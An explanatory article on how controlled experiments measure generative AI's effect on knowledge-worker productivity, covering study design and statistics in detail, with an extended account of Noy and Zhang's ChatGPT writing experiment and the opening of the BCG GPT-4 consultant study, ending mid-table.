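# Productivity studies of generative AI in knowledge work: what controlled experiments measure and what they miss

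## How a productivity experiment works

A productivity experiment compares people who do a task with a tool to people who do the same kind of task without it. The researchers record how long the work takes, how much people finish and how good it is, then estimate how much of the difference comes from the tool. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, economists and computer scientists have run many such experiments on generative AI, mostly in knowledge work, such as programming, consulting, law, accounting, research and other jobs in which people mainly handle information and solve non-routine problems. In *Knowledge-Worker Productivity*, Drucker (1999) credited 20th-century management with a fifty-fold rise in the productivity of manual workers in manufacturing, and thought a similar rise among knowledge workers was the most important contribution management could make in the 21st century.

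The tools in these experiments run on language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of human writing which words tend to follow which, and can use this to answer questions, draft text or write computer code. The user types in a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction, or a long document with a request at the end. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, is an assistant inside Word, Outlook and the meeting program Teams. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes how a worker can ask it to summarise a chain of emails, or to list what people in a video meeting have discussed in the last ten minutes. GitHub Copilot, a separate product, suggests code while a programmer types.

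### Output, hours and quality

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labour productivity as real output (output adjusted for price changes) divided by hours worked. Across an economy, prices give some idea of what that output is worth, but a memo inside a company has no price. Statisticians have the same problem with schools and hospitals, so they adjust the figures to count a good unit of output for more than a poor one, as The Productivity Institute describes. In experiments on knowledge work, productivity likewise means output per hour, adjusted for quality.

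Both halves of that definition matter. Take an invented analyst who has to write ten memos, some of which the client will be able to use and some not:

| Way of working | Hours | Memos written | Usable memos | Usable memos per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| With AI, hardly any checking | 8 | 10 | 6 | 0.75 |
| With AI, a lot of polishing | 12.5 | 10 | 9 | 0.72 |
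| With AI, same quality as before | 8 | 10 | 8 | 1.00 |

Judging by time alone suggests that the analyst who hardly checks has gained 20%, but their productivity has fallen by about 6%. Judging by quality alone favors the analyst who polishes, whose productivity has fallen by 10%. Only the last row shows a real gain. It also shows why percentages from different studies are easy to mix up, because 20% less time means 25% more output per hour. If the time falls by a share *s*, output per hour rises by 1/(1 − *s*) − 1, so halving the time doubles output per hour.

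Real work is seldom simply usable or unusable, so researchers either ask people to grade it or count finished pieces. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that AI can raise the number of lines of code or completed tasks without anyone getting more done, because the code can be wordier and programmers can split one task into several. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, count pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and assume that their usual size stays fairly stable within one company. Walsh, in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, reports Demirer's remark that the team could not judge the code's quality because they had no access to it, though at Microsoft they could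 see whether a reviewer had approved it. Demirer also finds the output of managers and salespeople much harder to measure, which is probably one reason so many of these experiments study programmers.

### Random assignment

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to anyone who asks for it, and a year later those who asked are getting more done than their colleagues. This proves little about the assistant, because the first to ask may well be the keenest or most capable workers, who might have pulled ahead anyway. Economists call this a selection effect, meaning that the people who end up with the tool differ systematically from those who don't.

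Random assignment is the usual remedy. A coin flip or lottery decides who gets the tool, and the people who work without it are the control group. Because the assignment doesn't depend on ambition or skill, the two groups are alike on average, and a later gap between them is evidence of the tool's effect. *Introduction to randomized evaluations*, from the research network J-PAL, is a plain guide to the method.

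Randomly assigned groups can still differ by chance, particularly in small samples. One trial that Cui and colleagues analysed involved 320 developers at the consulting firm Accenture. Before it began, the developers who later received GitHub Copilot were already saving 3.64 sets of code changes a week, against 2.56 in the control group. Researchers therefore usually publish a table comparing the groups at the start. J-PAL advises using large samples, since chance differences shrink as the groups grow.

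Most experiments randomise people. Dillon and colleagues report a trial at 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024, in which a random half of the 7,137 workers received a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. Researchers can also randomise tasks. Becker and colleagues, of the evaluation group METR, asked 16 experienced programmers to list real work they planned to do on their own software projects, 246 tasks in all. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI (mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, from February to June 2025). Each programmer did some tasks with AI allowed and some with it forbidden, so differences in skill between people matter much less, and 16 people can be enough to learn something. The programmers had to list the tasks before the coin flip because AI could otherwise have changed what counted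 as a task.

A third option is to randomise whole teams, because colleagues talk to each other. A programmer with an AI assistant may solve a problem for one without, which makes the control group look better and the tool look less useful than it is. Economists call this a spillover. Keeping each team in a single group limits most spillovers, but it leaves fewer independent draws, so the result is less precise. Microsoft's trial of GitHub Copilot randomised 616 of its 1,746 developers individually and the other 1,130 in teams of about six.

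Finally, an employer that plans to give everyone the tool can still randomize who gets it first. At the third company in Cui and colleagues' study, an unnamed electronics manufacturer, all 3,054 developers got GitHub Copilot in the autumn of 2023, some teams six weeks before others. A staggered rollout is easy to justify to staff, but the control group lasts only until everyone has the tool.

Researchers can also randomize two factors at once. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked either alone or in pairs, and either with or without AI, which gave four groups to compare.

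In a laboratory experiment, researchers recruit participants and assign them a task, as in the 2023 online experiment on ChatGPT and professional writing. A field experiment takes place at work. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), laboratory experiments are better for isolating why an effect occurs, while field experiments are better for learning how people behave in their actual jobs.

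Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but who drops out later can bias the comparison. *Rural Sanitation in Indonesia*, a J-PAL teaching case about a programme to get villagers to build toilets, gives an invented example. At the end of the programme, 79% of 1,000 households that took part own a toilet, against 60% of 1,000 that did not, so the effect is 19 percentage points. If half of the 210 households without toilets in the programme group refuse the final survey, ownership among those who answer rises to 88% and the apparent effect to 28 points, although no more toilets have been built. An AI trial would overstate the tool's benefit in the same way if the workers who got on badly with it stopped answering.

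### Being offered a tool and using it

Take-up, the share of people offered a tool who use it, can be very low. In the first two weeks of the Microsoft trial, in September 2022, only 8.5% of the developers offered GitHub Copilot signed up. That share rose to 42.5% after two reminder emails the following February.

The effect of having access to a tool differs from the effect of using it. The effect of access, which economists call the "intention-to-treat effect", is the average difference between everyone who got the offer and everyone who did not, whether or not they used the tool. If few people take up the offer, this effect will be small even if the tool is excellent. Comparing only the users with the control group brings back the selection effect, because people choose whether to use the tool.

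The way around this is a division:

effect on users = effect of access ÷ (share of the offered group who use the tool − share of the control group who use it)

In a hypothetical experiment, developers who are offered the tool finish 10.8 tasks a week and the control group finishes 10, so the effect of access is 0.8 tasks. Half of those offered the tool use it, as does a tenth of the control group, so the offer changed the behaviour of four people in ten. If those four account for the whole effect, they gained an average of 2 tasks a week each. This estimate applies only to people who use the tool because they were offered it, not to those who would never use it or would have found it anyway. It also assumes that the offer makes no difference to people who don't take it up.

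The estimated effect of an AI tool on its users depends on who counts as a user. Dillon and colleagues found that access to Microsoft 365 Copilot cut the time people spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, while the effect on users was 3.6 hours. They calculated the second figure by dividing the first by the share of workers with a licence who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Over 90% of workers with a licence tried it at least once, so counting all of them as users would have made the two figures nearly the same. The 3.6-hour figure is probably somewhat too high, because the division credits regular users with any time that occasional users saved. A company deciding whether to buy licences for everybody should look at the effect of access.

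Experiments report some results in hours or percentages and others in standard deviations (SDs). An SD measures how widely results vary between people, and researchers use it as a common unit when the original scale means little to outsiders. If grades on a writing task average 4 out of 7 with an SD of 1, a gain of 0.4 SD is 0.4 points. If the grades follow a bell curve, that gain would lift an average writer above about 66% of the control group. The size of an SD depends on who is in the sample. Developers at Microsoft completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week before the trial, with an SD of 1.49, because many of them had many weeks in which they completed none. Raising that average by a quarter is a gain of only 0.14 SD. The same rise would be much larger in SDs among people with steadier output.

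The standard deviation is easy to confuse with the standard error, which measures how uncertain an estimate is. An estimated effect of 20% with a standard error of 5 percentage points is compatible with a true effect of about 10% to 30%.

### Difference-in-differences

Often nobody flips a coin. A firm brings in AI at one office before another, and researchers come along later with the records. Difference-in-differences is a method for such cases. It needs at least four numbers, here the reports that two invented offices finish in a week:

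| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office that adopts AI | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Office that has not adopted AI | 8 | 10 | +2 |

Comparing the offices afterwards gives a gain of 4 reports a week, but the adopting office was already ahead by 2. Comparing the adopting office with its own past also gives 4, but the other office improved by 2 without AI, perhaps because it was a busy season. Subtracting the other office's improvement from the adopting office's leaves 4 − 2 = 2 reports a week as the estimated effect of AI.

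The estimate assumes that without AI both offices would have grown by the same number of reports. If they would instead have grown by the same percentage, the adopting office would have gone from 10 to 12.5 reports without AI, and the estimated effect would be 1.5 reports.

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the change they are studying, so they look for signs that their assumption about it is wrong. In *When Less Is More* (2026), a firm's branches lowered a target for staff use of an AI assistant from 200 queries to 100, at different times chosen by local personnel teams. The researchers checked whether the branches were already on different paths before the change, and whether a branch's characteristics predicted when it switched, and found no sign of either. Such checks give some reassurance about the period before the change, but they cannot rule out that something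 else changed in a branch in the same month as the target.

The method is also useful in randomised trials. Dillon and colleagues could have compared the two groups only at the end, but time spent on email varies so much between workers that using each worker's earlier weeks gave a far more precise estimate.

### Three things called retention

"Retention" has at least three meanings in this literature. One is continued use, or whether people still use the tool weeks or months later. In Dillon and colleagues' trial, weekly use of Microsoft 365 Copilot peaked at 55% of licence holders just after they got access and settled at around 37% in the last two months.

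Staff retention is whether workers stay in their jobs. It comes up mainly because Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found that fairly new customer-support agents resigned less often after their employer introduced an AI assistant.

Skill retention is how well people perform later without AI, so researchers have to take the tool away to measure it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 1,174 adults solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant, then all did another exercise without one. Those who had used the assistant did no worse on the second exercise than the control group. None of the three kinds of retention guarantees the others. For example, someone can use a tool every day and stay with the firm for years but still lose the ability to do the work alone.

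### Tasks, jobs and firms

A task is a piece of work with a defined end, such as writing a memo or fixing a bug. A job includes many tasks, as well as meetings, waiting and coordinating with other people. A firm's output is what it produces for its customers, which depends on coordinating many jobs.

A productivity gain on one task becomes a smaller gain for the whole job, and may be smaller still for the firm. Suppose AI lets someone write memos with 25% more output per hour, and memos take up 8 hours of a 40-hour week. The same memos now take 6.4 hours, which saves 1.6 hours, or 4% of the week. The job's output rises by about 4% if the worker fills that time with equally valuable work, and doesn't rise if the time goes unused. If every memo then waits three days for a manager who is no faster than before, the firm may gain nothing. Dillon and colleagues found a similar pattern among regular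 users of Copilot, who spent much less time on email but did not write significantly more documents or change how much time they spent in meetings.

It is also hard to isolate AI's effect from a firm's overall productivity, because a firm that becomes more productive in the year it buys AI could have done so for many reasons. BLS's *Productivity* lists several things besides new technology that can raise output per hour, including machinery, education, managerial skill, work processes and the movement of resources between industries.

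Most experiments on generative AI measure performance on a task, because a task has a start, an end and a product that someone can grade. In the laboratory, researchers usually pick a task that suits the tool and tell people to use the tool. At work, people have to find out for themselves which parts of their job it helps with.

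## The online experiment on professional writing

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Noy and Zhang, two economics doctoral students at MIT, began paying professionals to write press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Partway through, they gave half of the participants access to ChatGPT. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science* in July 2023, reports that people with access took about 40% less time and earned grades about 18% higher. Researchers still reanalyse the data, but the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which newer models from OpenAI and its rivals have long since surpassed, so the results show what the tool could do in February 2023.

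### Participants, tasks and pay

Noy and Zhang's final sample was 453 college-educated professionals recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in online studies for pay. Of these, 42% were managers, and the rest were grant writers, consultants, data analysts, marketers and human resources staff. On average, participants had about ten years' experience in their occupation and earned about $70,000 a year.

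Noy and Zhang had filed a plan in the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of economics experiments, for 600 participants, about 30% of them managers. Filing a plan in advance makes it harder for researchers to choose their measures after seeing which one gives the best result. The experiment fell short of 600 participants, which makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. Managers also made up a larger share of the sample than planned, so they count for more in the averages.

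Each participant did two writing tasks suited to their occupation, in random order, and each task took 20 to 30 minutes. The examples in MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* include a cover letter for a grant application, an email about a company reorganisation and a plan for deciding which customers should get push notifications. Most participants said they had done similar work before, and they rated the tasks as realistic.

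Pay depended on quality because a flat fee would have given participants little reason to write well. Everyone got $10 plus a bonus, for an average of about $17 an hour, compared with Prolific's usual $12. Participants were randomly assigned to one of three pay schemes. The linear scheme (40% of people) paid $1 per text for every point of its grade, on a scale from 1 to 7. The convex scheme (another 40%) paid an additional $3 for a grade of 6 or 7. The remaining 20% had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task and could lose their bonus if they stopped working early.

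### The Overleaf sign-up and the minute-by-minute snapshots

Participants wrote their first text before Noy and Zhang introduced any tool. A second random draw then decided who would be offered ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group includes everyone who received the offer, whether or not they used the tool. This group opened accounts, entered set prompts, uploaded screenshots as proof and received brief guidance. Noy and Zhang told them they could use ChatGPT on the second task if they found it useful.

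The control group also had to open an account, but with Overleaf, an online editor for technical documents. This took roughly the same effort as signing up for ChatGPT, so any tiredness or annoyance from registering could affect both groups and would not be mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT. Fewer than 5% of the control group went on to use Overleaf. The two sign-ups were presumably not equally exciting, since many people had never tried ChatGPT in February 2023 and it was much more novel than a document editor.

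Everyone wrote one text before the groups were assigned, so Noy and Zhang could compare how much each person changed between the first task and the second. This is again a difference-in-differences calculation, but here the groups were assigned at random.

The survey software saved a copy of each participant's text every minute and counted the words added or altered. Noy and Zhang used these snapshots to check the times that participants reported, and the results were very similar on both measures. The snapshots also helped them detect ChatGPT use, because a large block of text that appears within one minute almost certainly came from somewhere else.

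Before the end of the experiment, 6% of the control group and 11% of the ChatGPT group dropped out. If the extra dropouts in the ChatGPT group were people who got on badly with the tool, the results would overstate its benefits. Noy and Zhang argue that comparing each person with their own first task should remove this distortion. The comparison does remove fixed differences in ability, but it can't correct for people leaving because ChatGPT in particular didn't suit them.

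Noy and Zhang also used a stricter test called Lee bounds. The control group kept 94% of its participants and the ChatGPT group kept 89%, so about 5% of the remaining control participants (0.05 ÷ 0.94) have no counterpart in the ChatGPT group. The method calculates the effect twice, once without the slowest 5% of the remaining control participants and once without the fastest 5%. The two estimates bracket the true effect on people who would have stayed in either group, provided the ChatGPT offer didn't make anyone stay who would otherwise have left. They report that their results hold up well under this test.

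### How much three graders can tell

Experienced professionals from the same occupations as the writers graded the texts, three to each text, without knowing which writers had access to ChatGPT. Noy and Zhang paid the graders a base fee plus a bonus, which was larger the more closely their grades matched those of others reading the same texts.

When two graders marked the same text, their grades agreed only modestly, with a correlation of 0.44. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always ranked texts identically, and 0 would mean that one grader's marks did not help predict the other's. It is therefore unclear how far the average of three graders' marks can be trusted.

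Treat each grade as the sum of two parts, the quality that graders agree on and the personal taste (or mood) of one grader. A correlation of 0.44 means that the shared part makes up 44% of the variance in single grades and the personal part 56%. Averaging three graders leaves the shared part alone and divides the personal part by three, which gives 0.56 ÷ 3 = 0.187. The reliability of the average is the shared part divided by the total:

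reliability = 0.44 ÷ (0.44 + 0.187) ≈ 0.70

About 70% of the variation in three-grader averages reflects something the graders agree on, and the rest is noise. For *k* graders whose grades correlate at *r*, reliability is *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Reliability would have been 0.61 with two graders and 0.80 with five. Noy and Zhang had considered using about two graders from the freelancing site Upwork or four to five from Prolific.

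A reliability of 0.70 is a little low for judging one person's writing, but it matters much less when comparing two groups of more than 200 people, because differences between graders mostly average out. Noise still shrinks an effect measured in SDs, since it widens the spread of grades without moving the averages. Noy and Zhang's regression uses individual grades, so the SD in their results is probably that of a single grade. If so, an effect of 0.45 SD would be about 0.68 SD of the quality that graders agree on (0.45 ÷ √0.44, where 0.44 is the reliability of a single grade).

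The grades could be reliable and still be a poor measure of quality. Nobody checked the texts for factual accuracy, and graders whose bonuses depended on agreeing with others had some reason to reward smooth, conventional writing, the kind ChatGPT wrote best.

### Time and grades

The table gives the published averages. The first-task averages cover all participants, but the second-task averages exclude people who had to spend exactly 15 minutes, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

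| | Control group | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| Minutes on second task | 27 | 17 |
| Grade on first task (1–7) | 3.63 | 3.77 |
| Grade on second task (1–7) | 3.80 | 4.53 |

After adjusting for the first task, Noy and Zhang estimate that access saved 11 minutes, or 0.75 SD (95% confidence interval about 8 to 14 minutes). The whole distribution of times shifted, so the saving wasn't confined to a few very fast people.

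Grades rose by 0.45 SD according to the paper's text, while its chart shows 0.41 with an interval of 0.23 to 0.59. The graders also scored writing quality, content and originality separately, and all three rose by similar amounts.

The 18% rise in grades is a bit generous, though. It is close to the raw gap on the second task, 4.53 against 3.80, but the ChatGPT group already led by 0.15 points on the first task, before it was offered ChatGPT. Subtracting that lead leaves a gain of about 0.6 points, or 15%. Percentages don't mean much on this seven-point scale, since it starts at 1 and nobody knows whether a 6 is worth twice as much to an employer as a 3.

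The 40% cut in time is easier to interpret. Writing a text in 16 minutes instead of 27 means finishing 69% more texts per hour. An early draft of the paper combined speed and quality in one number, earnings per minute. Under the linear scheme, control participants earned an average of $3.80 on their second text for 27 minutes of work, or 14 cents a minute. The ChatGPT group earned $4.53 for 17 minutes, or 27 cents a minute. That is nearly double, but it depends on pay rates that the two researchers set for the experiment.

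Participants could have used ChatGPT to save time but produce worse work, or to produce better work without saving time. The 15-minute scheme was meant to rule out this trade-off by giving everyone the same amount of time. Under this scheme, grades were 0.33 SD higher for people with access to ChatGPT, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The scheme included only about 90 people, and the two groups already had different average grades beforehand, so we can conclude only that this result doesn't contradict the others.

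### The effect on people who used ChatGPT

In the ChatGPT group, 92% of participants opened an account and 80% used ChatGPT on the second task. Nearly a third of all participants had tried ChatGPT before the experiment, and Noy and Zhang estimate from participants' answers and the snapshots that 10–20% of the control group used it on the tasks. The 11-minute difference is therefore between a group in which most people used ChatGPT and one in which a few did.

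Dividing by the difference in usage gives an estimate of the effect on users. If 10% of the control group used ChatGPT, the difference is 70 percentage points, and if 20% did, it is 60:

- time: 11 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 16 minutes, or 11 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 18 minutes
- grades: 0.45 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.64 SD, or 0.45 ÷ 0.6 = 0.75 SD

The control group's 27-minute average includes some people who used ChatGPT and finished quickly. If ChatGPT saves everyone the same amount of time, the average without them would have been about 29 to 31 minutes, and a typical user would have needed 12 or 13 minutes, less than half the time the same person would have taken without ChatGPT.

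These figures apply only to the 60–70% of participants whose use of ChatGPT depended on the lottery. Noy and Zhang describe their main results as lower bounds on the effect of using ChatGPT. They adjust these results upwards in the supplement using two-stage least squares, which in its simplest form is the same division.

In an online experiment, researchers can't easily stop the control group from using a chatbot, since they can't see what else is on a participant's screen. Such use was still modest in February 2023. As more people keep a chatbot open all day, the difference in usage that random assignment can create shrinks, and estimates that divide by that difference become less reliable.

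### Weak and strong writers

In the control group, each extra point on the first task was associated with an extra 0.41 points on the second, comparing grades from the same grader. In the ChatGPT group, the increase was only 0.14 points. Noy and Zhang conclude that access to ChatGPT erased more than half of the initial inequality between writers.

Straight lines with those slopes through the group averages give the expected second grade for each first grade. Someone who got a 2 on the first task would be expected to get about 3.1 on the second without ChatGPT and 4.3 with it. Someone who got a 6 would be expected to get about 4.7 without it and 4.9 with it. Most people with a 6 got a lower grade the second time even in the control group, partly because a high grade from one grader involves some luck. So weak writers gained more than a point in quality and strong writers almost nothing, although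 both saved about 10 minutes.

One explanation is that ChatGPT teaches or supports weaker writers. A simpler one is that most people handed in ChatGPT's text, in which case the grade has little to do with who submitted it. If the grades of the 80% who used the tool had been unrelated to their earlier grades, and the other 20% had carried on as in the control group, the slope would have been 0.2 × 0.41 ≈ 0.08. The actual slope of 0.14 isn't far from that. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* calls this behaviour "passive pasting" and suggests that it accounts for much of the levelling in simple writing tasks. Noy and Zhang didn't ask for a third text without ChatGPT, so their data can't show whether anyone became a better writer.

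### What people did with the text

Noy and Zhang wanted to know whether participants worked with ChatGPT or let it do the job, and the evidence points to the latter. Thirty-three percent said they had submitted its first answer unedited, and 53% said they had edited it. These shares add up to more than the 80% who used ChatGPT, so they probably refer to users only. Those who edited were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in a large block of text, and most were active for no more than two minutes. The edits that Noy and Zhang examined were mostly superficial, such as filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence.

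Editing ChatGPT's output didn't raise grades. Participants who stayed active for longer after pasting it in got no better grades than those who submitted almost at once. That comparison alone is weak evidence, since nobody randomised the editing and people may have spent longer on drafts that needed more work. But Noy and Zhang also had the graders score raw ChatGPT output, and participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher on average than the raw output.

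Perhaps people edited little because it wasn't worth their time. At Prolific's usual rate, five minutes are worth $1, so under the linear scheme five more minutes of editing made sense only if they raised the grade by a full point. Under the convex scheme, moving a text from a 5 to a 6 earned an extra $4, which would justify 20 minutes. Yet people on that scheme cut their time by about as much as the others did. Noy and Zhang's March 2023 working paper adds that editing didn't help under the convex scheme either. It also reports that 68% of people submitted unedited text, a figure that still appears in older accounts of the experiment, but the published figure is less than half of that.

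Some participants thought ChatGPT's writing was better than their own. After the second task, Noy and Zhang showed 30% of the ChatGPT group the text they had written for the first task and let them change it with ChatGPT. Of these, 19% replaced their text, 17% used ChatGPT to edit it, and 64% kept it as it was. Noy and Zhang take this as a sign that people valued ChatGPT for quality as well as speed, which seems right for the roughly one-third who changed their text.

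*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) examines how the writing itself changed. It analyzes 138 emails by the managers and HR professionals, who were all asked to write a company-wide email on a sensitive topic. It uses a language model's internal features to check the emails for more than 5,000 concepts, from particular phrases to tones of voice, and tests statistically whether access to ChatGPT made each concept more or less common. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the procedure caps the probability of five or more false positives at 5%. With this cap, it finds 128 concepts that changed in frequency.

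With access to ChatGPT, the phrase "I hope this email finds you well" became much more common, as did "in addition" and "we believe". Exclamation marks and casual uses of words like "so" and "get" declined. Language expressing understanding, reassurance and collaboration increased, which may be why graders preferred the emails. The analysis doesn't test this, because it compares texts by access to ChatGPT and doesn't include the grades.

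Graders gave higher marks for originality even as the emails' wording became more alike. Both can be true because someone who reads a handful of texts can't easily see how similar a few hundred of them are, though an employer whose staff all sent similar emails would notice sooner.

### Why generic writing suited ChatGPT

In a real company, the person writing the email about a reorganisation knows which teams are merging, what the chief executive promised last spring and which sentence will upset the staff in one particular office. ChatGPT has none of this information until someone types it in, which takes time. The experiment's instructions had to make sense to hundreds of strangers, so everything a participant needed was in a short description that they could paste into ChatGPT. The chatbot then had the same information as the participant and wrote faster, in a style that graders preferred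 to the average participant's. This left participants little to add, which explains why editing did no good.

The texts also did not have to be accurate. GPT-3.5 made things up fairly often, and at work someone has to catch such errors before the text reaches a client. Participants could skip that step without losing pay, so the 11-minute saving accounts for almost no checking time. A worker who had to verify every claim would have saved less time, and perhaps none on a text full of figures.

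Noy and Zhang deliberately chose short tasks that didn't require factual accuracy or knowledge of a particular employer. They needed assignments that anonymous people in many companies could do. They also thought that requiring accuracy would either make the tasks artificial, such as googling one or two facts and reporting them, or cost too much, because someone would have to fact-check every open-ended answer. Noy told MIT News that the speed benefits would be smaller in the real world, where people have to write their own prompts and check the facts. Measuring how much smaller requires experiments in which the facts matter, including some of the later ones with consultants and analysts.

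### Two weeks and two months later

Noy and Zhang surveyed participants again two weeks and two months later to find out whether they would keep using ChatGPT on their own after the experiment. The response rates were 92% and 83%, and they didn't differ between the groups.

| Used ChatGPT in their job in the past week | Control group | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| After two weeks | 18% | 34% |
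| After two months | 27% | 42% |

Introducing people to the chatbot during a survey of roughly an hour nearly doubled the share who were using it at work two weeks later. Six weeks after that, the shares in both the introduced group and the comparison group had risen by eight or nine percentage points, so the gap was nearly the same. Noy and Zhang infer that lack of knowledge or experience was holding people back, because otherwise those who needed only a first try would have found the tool on their own. Participants reported their own use and knew which chatbot the researchers were interested in, so the gap may be somewhat inflated. The question also counts a single use in a week the same as constant use.

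Two weeks after the experiment, people using ChatGPT in their real jobs rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.4 during the experiment. Noy and Zhang attributed the drop to real tasks being longer and more complicated. At work, people used it to write recommendation letters, answer customers, brainstorm, draft emails and edit.

The non-users fell into three groups of about equal size. Some didn't know about ChatGPT or had no account, some worked where it was banned or usually unavailable during the day, and the rest said it wasn't useful in their job. Most of this last group said this was because ChatGPT lacked the specific knowledge their writing depended on. One explained that their writing was tailored to their customers and relied on real-time information. The experiment's tasks did not include these features.

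People with access to ChatGPT also enjoyed the task more, by about half a standard deviation. They became more worried about AI replacing workers in their occupation, but also more excited about what it might do for them. These changes in attitude had disappeared by the first follow-up, perhaps because the novelty wore off or because the control group had since heard so much about ChatGPT that the two groups' attitudes had converged.

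### The limits that Noy and Zhang state

Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks favoured ChatGPT. They chose a narrow range of occupations, and the tasks required clear, persuasive and fairly generic prose, qualities they describe as arguably the chatbot's main strengths. Each task also came with explicit instructions, whereas much of white-collar work is deciding what to write.

Participants also had different incentives from most office workers. They earned more by producing good generic text quickly, and could leave once they finished. Office workers are usually rewarded with promotion or keeping their jobs, and may do better by looking busy or developing a recognisable style. They also have less reason to hurry if finishing a report early means being given another one.

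Some of these limits may matter less than they appear to. Noy and Zhang point out that newer versions of ChatGPT were already more accurate, that some could search the internet, and that companies could supply the missing context by building customised models. They also suspect that on open-ended work people would go back and forth with the chatbot instead of pasting its first answer, which would make human skill matter more than it did in their experiment. They can't test this with their data, because hardly any participants had a reason to work that way.

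Noy and Zhang studied people working alone, over a single session. The experiment didn't include colleagues, managers or customers, who can change what faster writing is worth. Before ChatGPT, a well-written message showed that somebody had put effort into it. Noy and Zhang suggest that customers may value such messages less once they know that a machine can write them in seconds. If so, part of the gain in quality would last only while few people had the tool.

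Noy and Zhang guessed that the direct effect on productivity in the real economy would be somewhat lower than in their experiment. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) pooled the early studies across many tasks and industries and estimated an average gain of 17%, compared with the 69% increase in texts per hour in Noy and Zhang's experiment. The studies vary a great deal and don't all measure productivity in the same way. Coupé and Wu also found some evidence that experiments show larger gains than studies without random assignment.

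## Short experiments with consultants, analysts and managers

Participants in Noy and Zhang's experiment wrote press releases and emails, which had no right answer and needed no information beyond the brief. Later experiments with consultants, analysts and managers were also short, but they added tasks that people could get clearly wrong and tasks that required spreadsheets, long reports or other software. AI saved time on most of these tasks, but its effect on quality ranged from a large gain to a serious loss.

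### 758 consultants and GPT-4

The best-known of these experiments took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm that accepts about 1% of applicants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) tested the end-of-April 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with 758 of the firm's consultants, most of them early in their careers. A first version of the paper came out in September 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published it in March 2026.

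A random half of the consultants (385 people) developed a new product, and the other half (373) advised a company on its brands. Everyone first did a similar task without AI to measure their baseline skill. A second random draw then split them into three groups. The control group worked without AI, the "GPT only" group got GPT-4 through a company website, and the "GPT + overview" group got GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts.

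Good work counted towards participants' annual bonuses, but the weakest 5% lost that credit. The firm reported the results of the top 20% to their supervisors. Participants earned nothing extra for working faster, whereas those in Noy and Zhang's study could finish early and leave. Of those offered GPT-4, 97.6% used it at least once, so the effect of access is close to the effect on users.

### Eighteen questions about a shoe

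The product-development consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market or sport and plan its launch. They answered up to 18 questions, with tasks such as listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a memo to inspire employees. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had tested the questions beforehand to make sure GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts.

| | Control group | GPT only | GPT + overview |
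|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |

Grades rose by 30% with GPT-4 alone and by 34% with GPT-4 plus the overview. On average, the two AI groups completed 12.2% more questions and took 25.1% less time to reach the last one. Adding these two figures together would count the same gain twice, because everyone had the same total time and people who work faster also get through more questions.

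Ten MBA students graded the answers, with three grading each one. GPT-4 also graded them and scored the AI groups 1.2 to 1.3 points above the control group, nearly the same gap as the human graders found. But GPT-4 gave the control group 7.1, while the human graders gave it 4.4, so the gap in GPT-4's grades was only 17–19% of the control group's score.

The gain of about 2.9 SD for the GPT-only group can't be compared directly with the 0.45 SD in Noy and Zhang's experiment, because each consultant's score here is an average over as many as 18 answers, which makes the SD much smaller. The paper's rank test gives a more intuitive measure. In random pairings of a GPT-only consultant with a control consultant, the one with GPT-4 had the higher average grade about 93% of the time.

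Older accounts give a larger quality gain than the published figure of about 32%. For example, *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites the 2023 version and puts the gain at over 40%.

Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), an article marking the journal publication, reports that consultants who scored in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%. The published chart behind these figures compares AI users' main-task grades with their own baseline grades, without subtracting the control group's change. Some of the difference would probably have appeared without AI, because luck affects the baseline grades. Lower scorers also gained more in Noy and Zhang's experiment, but the gap between 31% and 11% is probably too wide.

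### The brand case

The other half of the consultants worked on a case like those BCG uses in job interviews. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had to tell the chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to get the arithmetic right but miss those details, so anyone who pasted in the files and accepted its answer would recommend the wrong brand.

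| | Control group | GPT only | GPT + overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Grade for coherence (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
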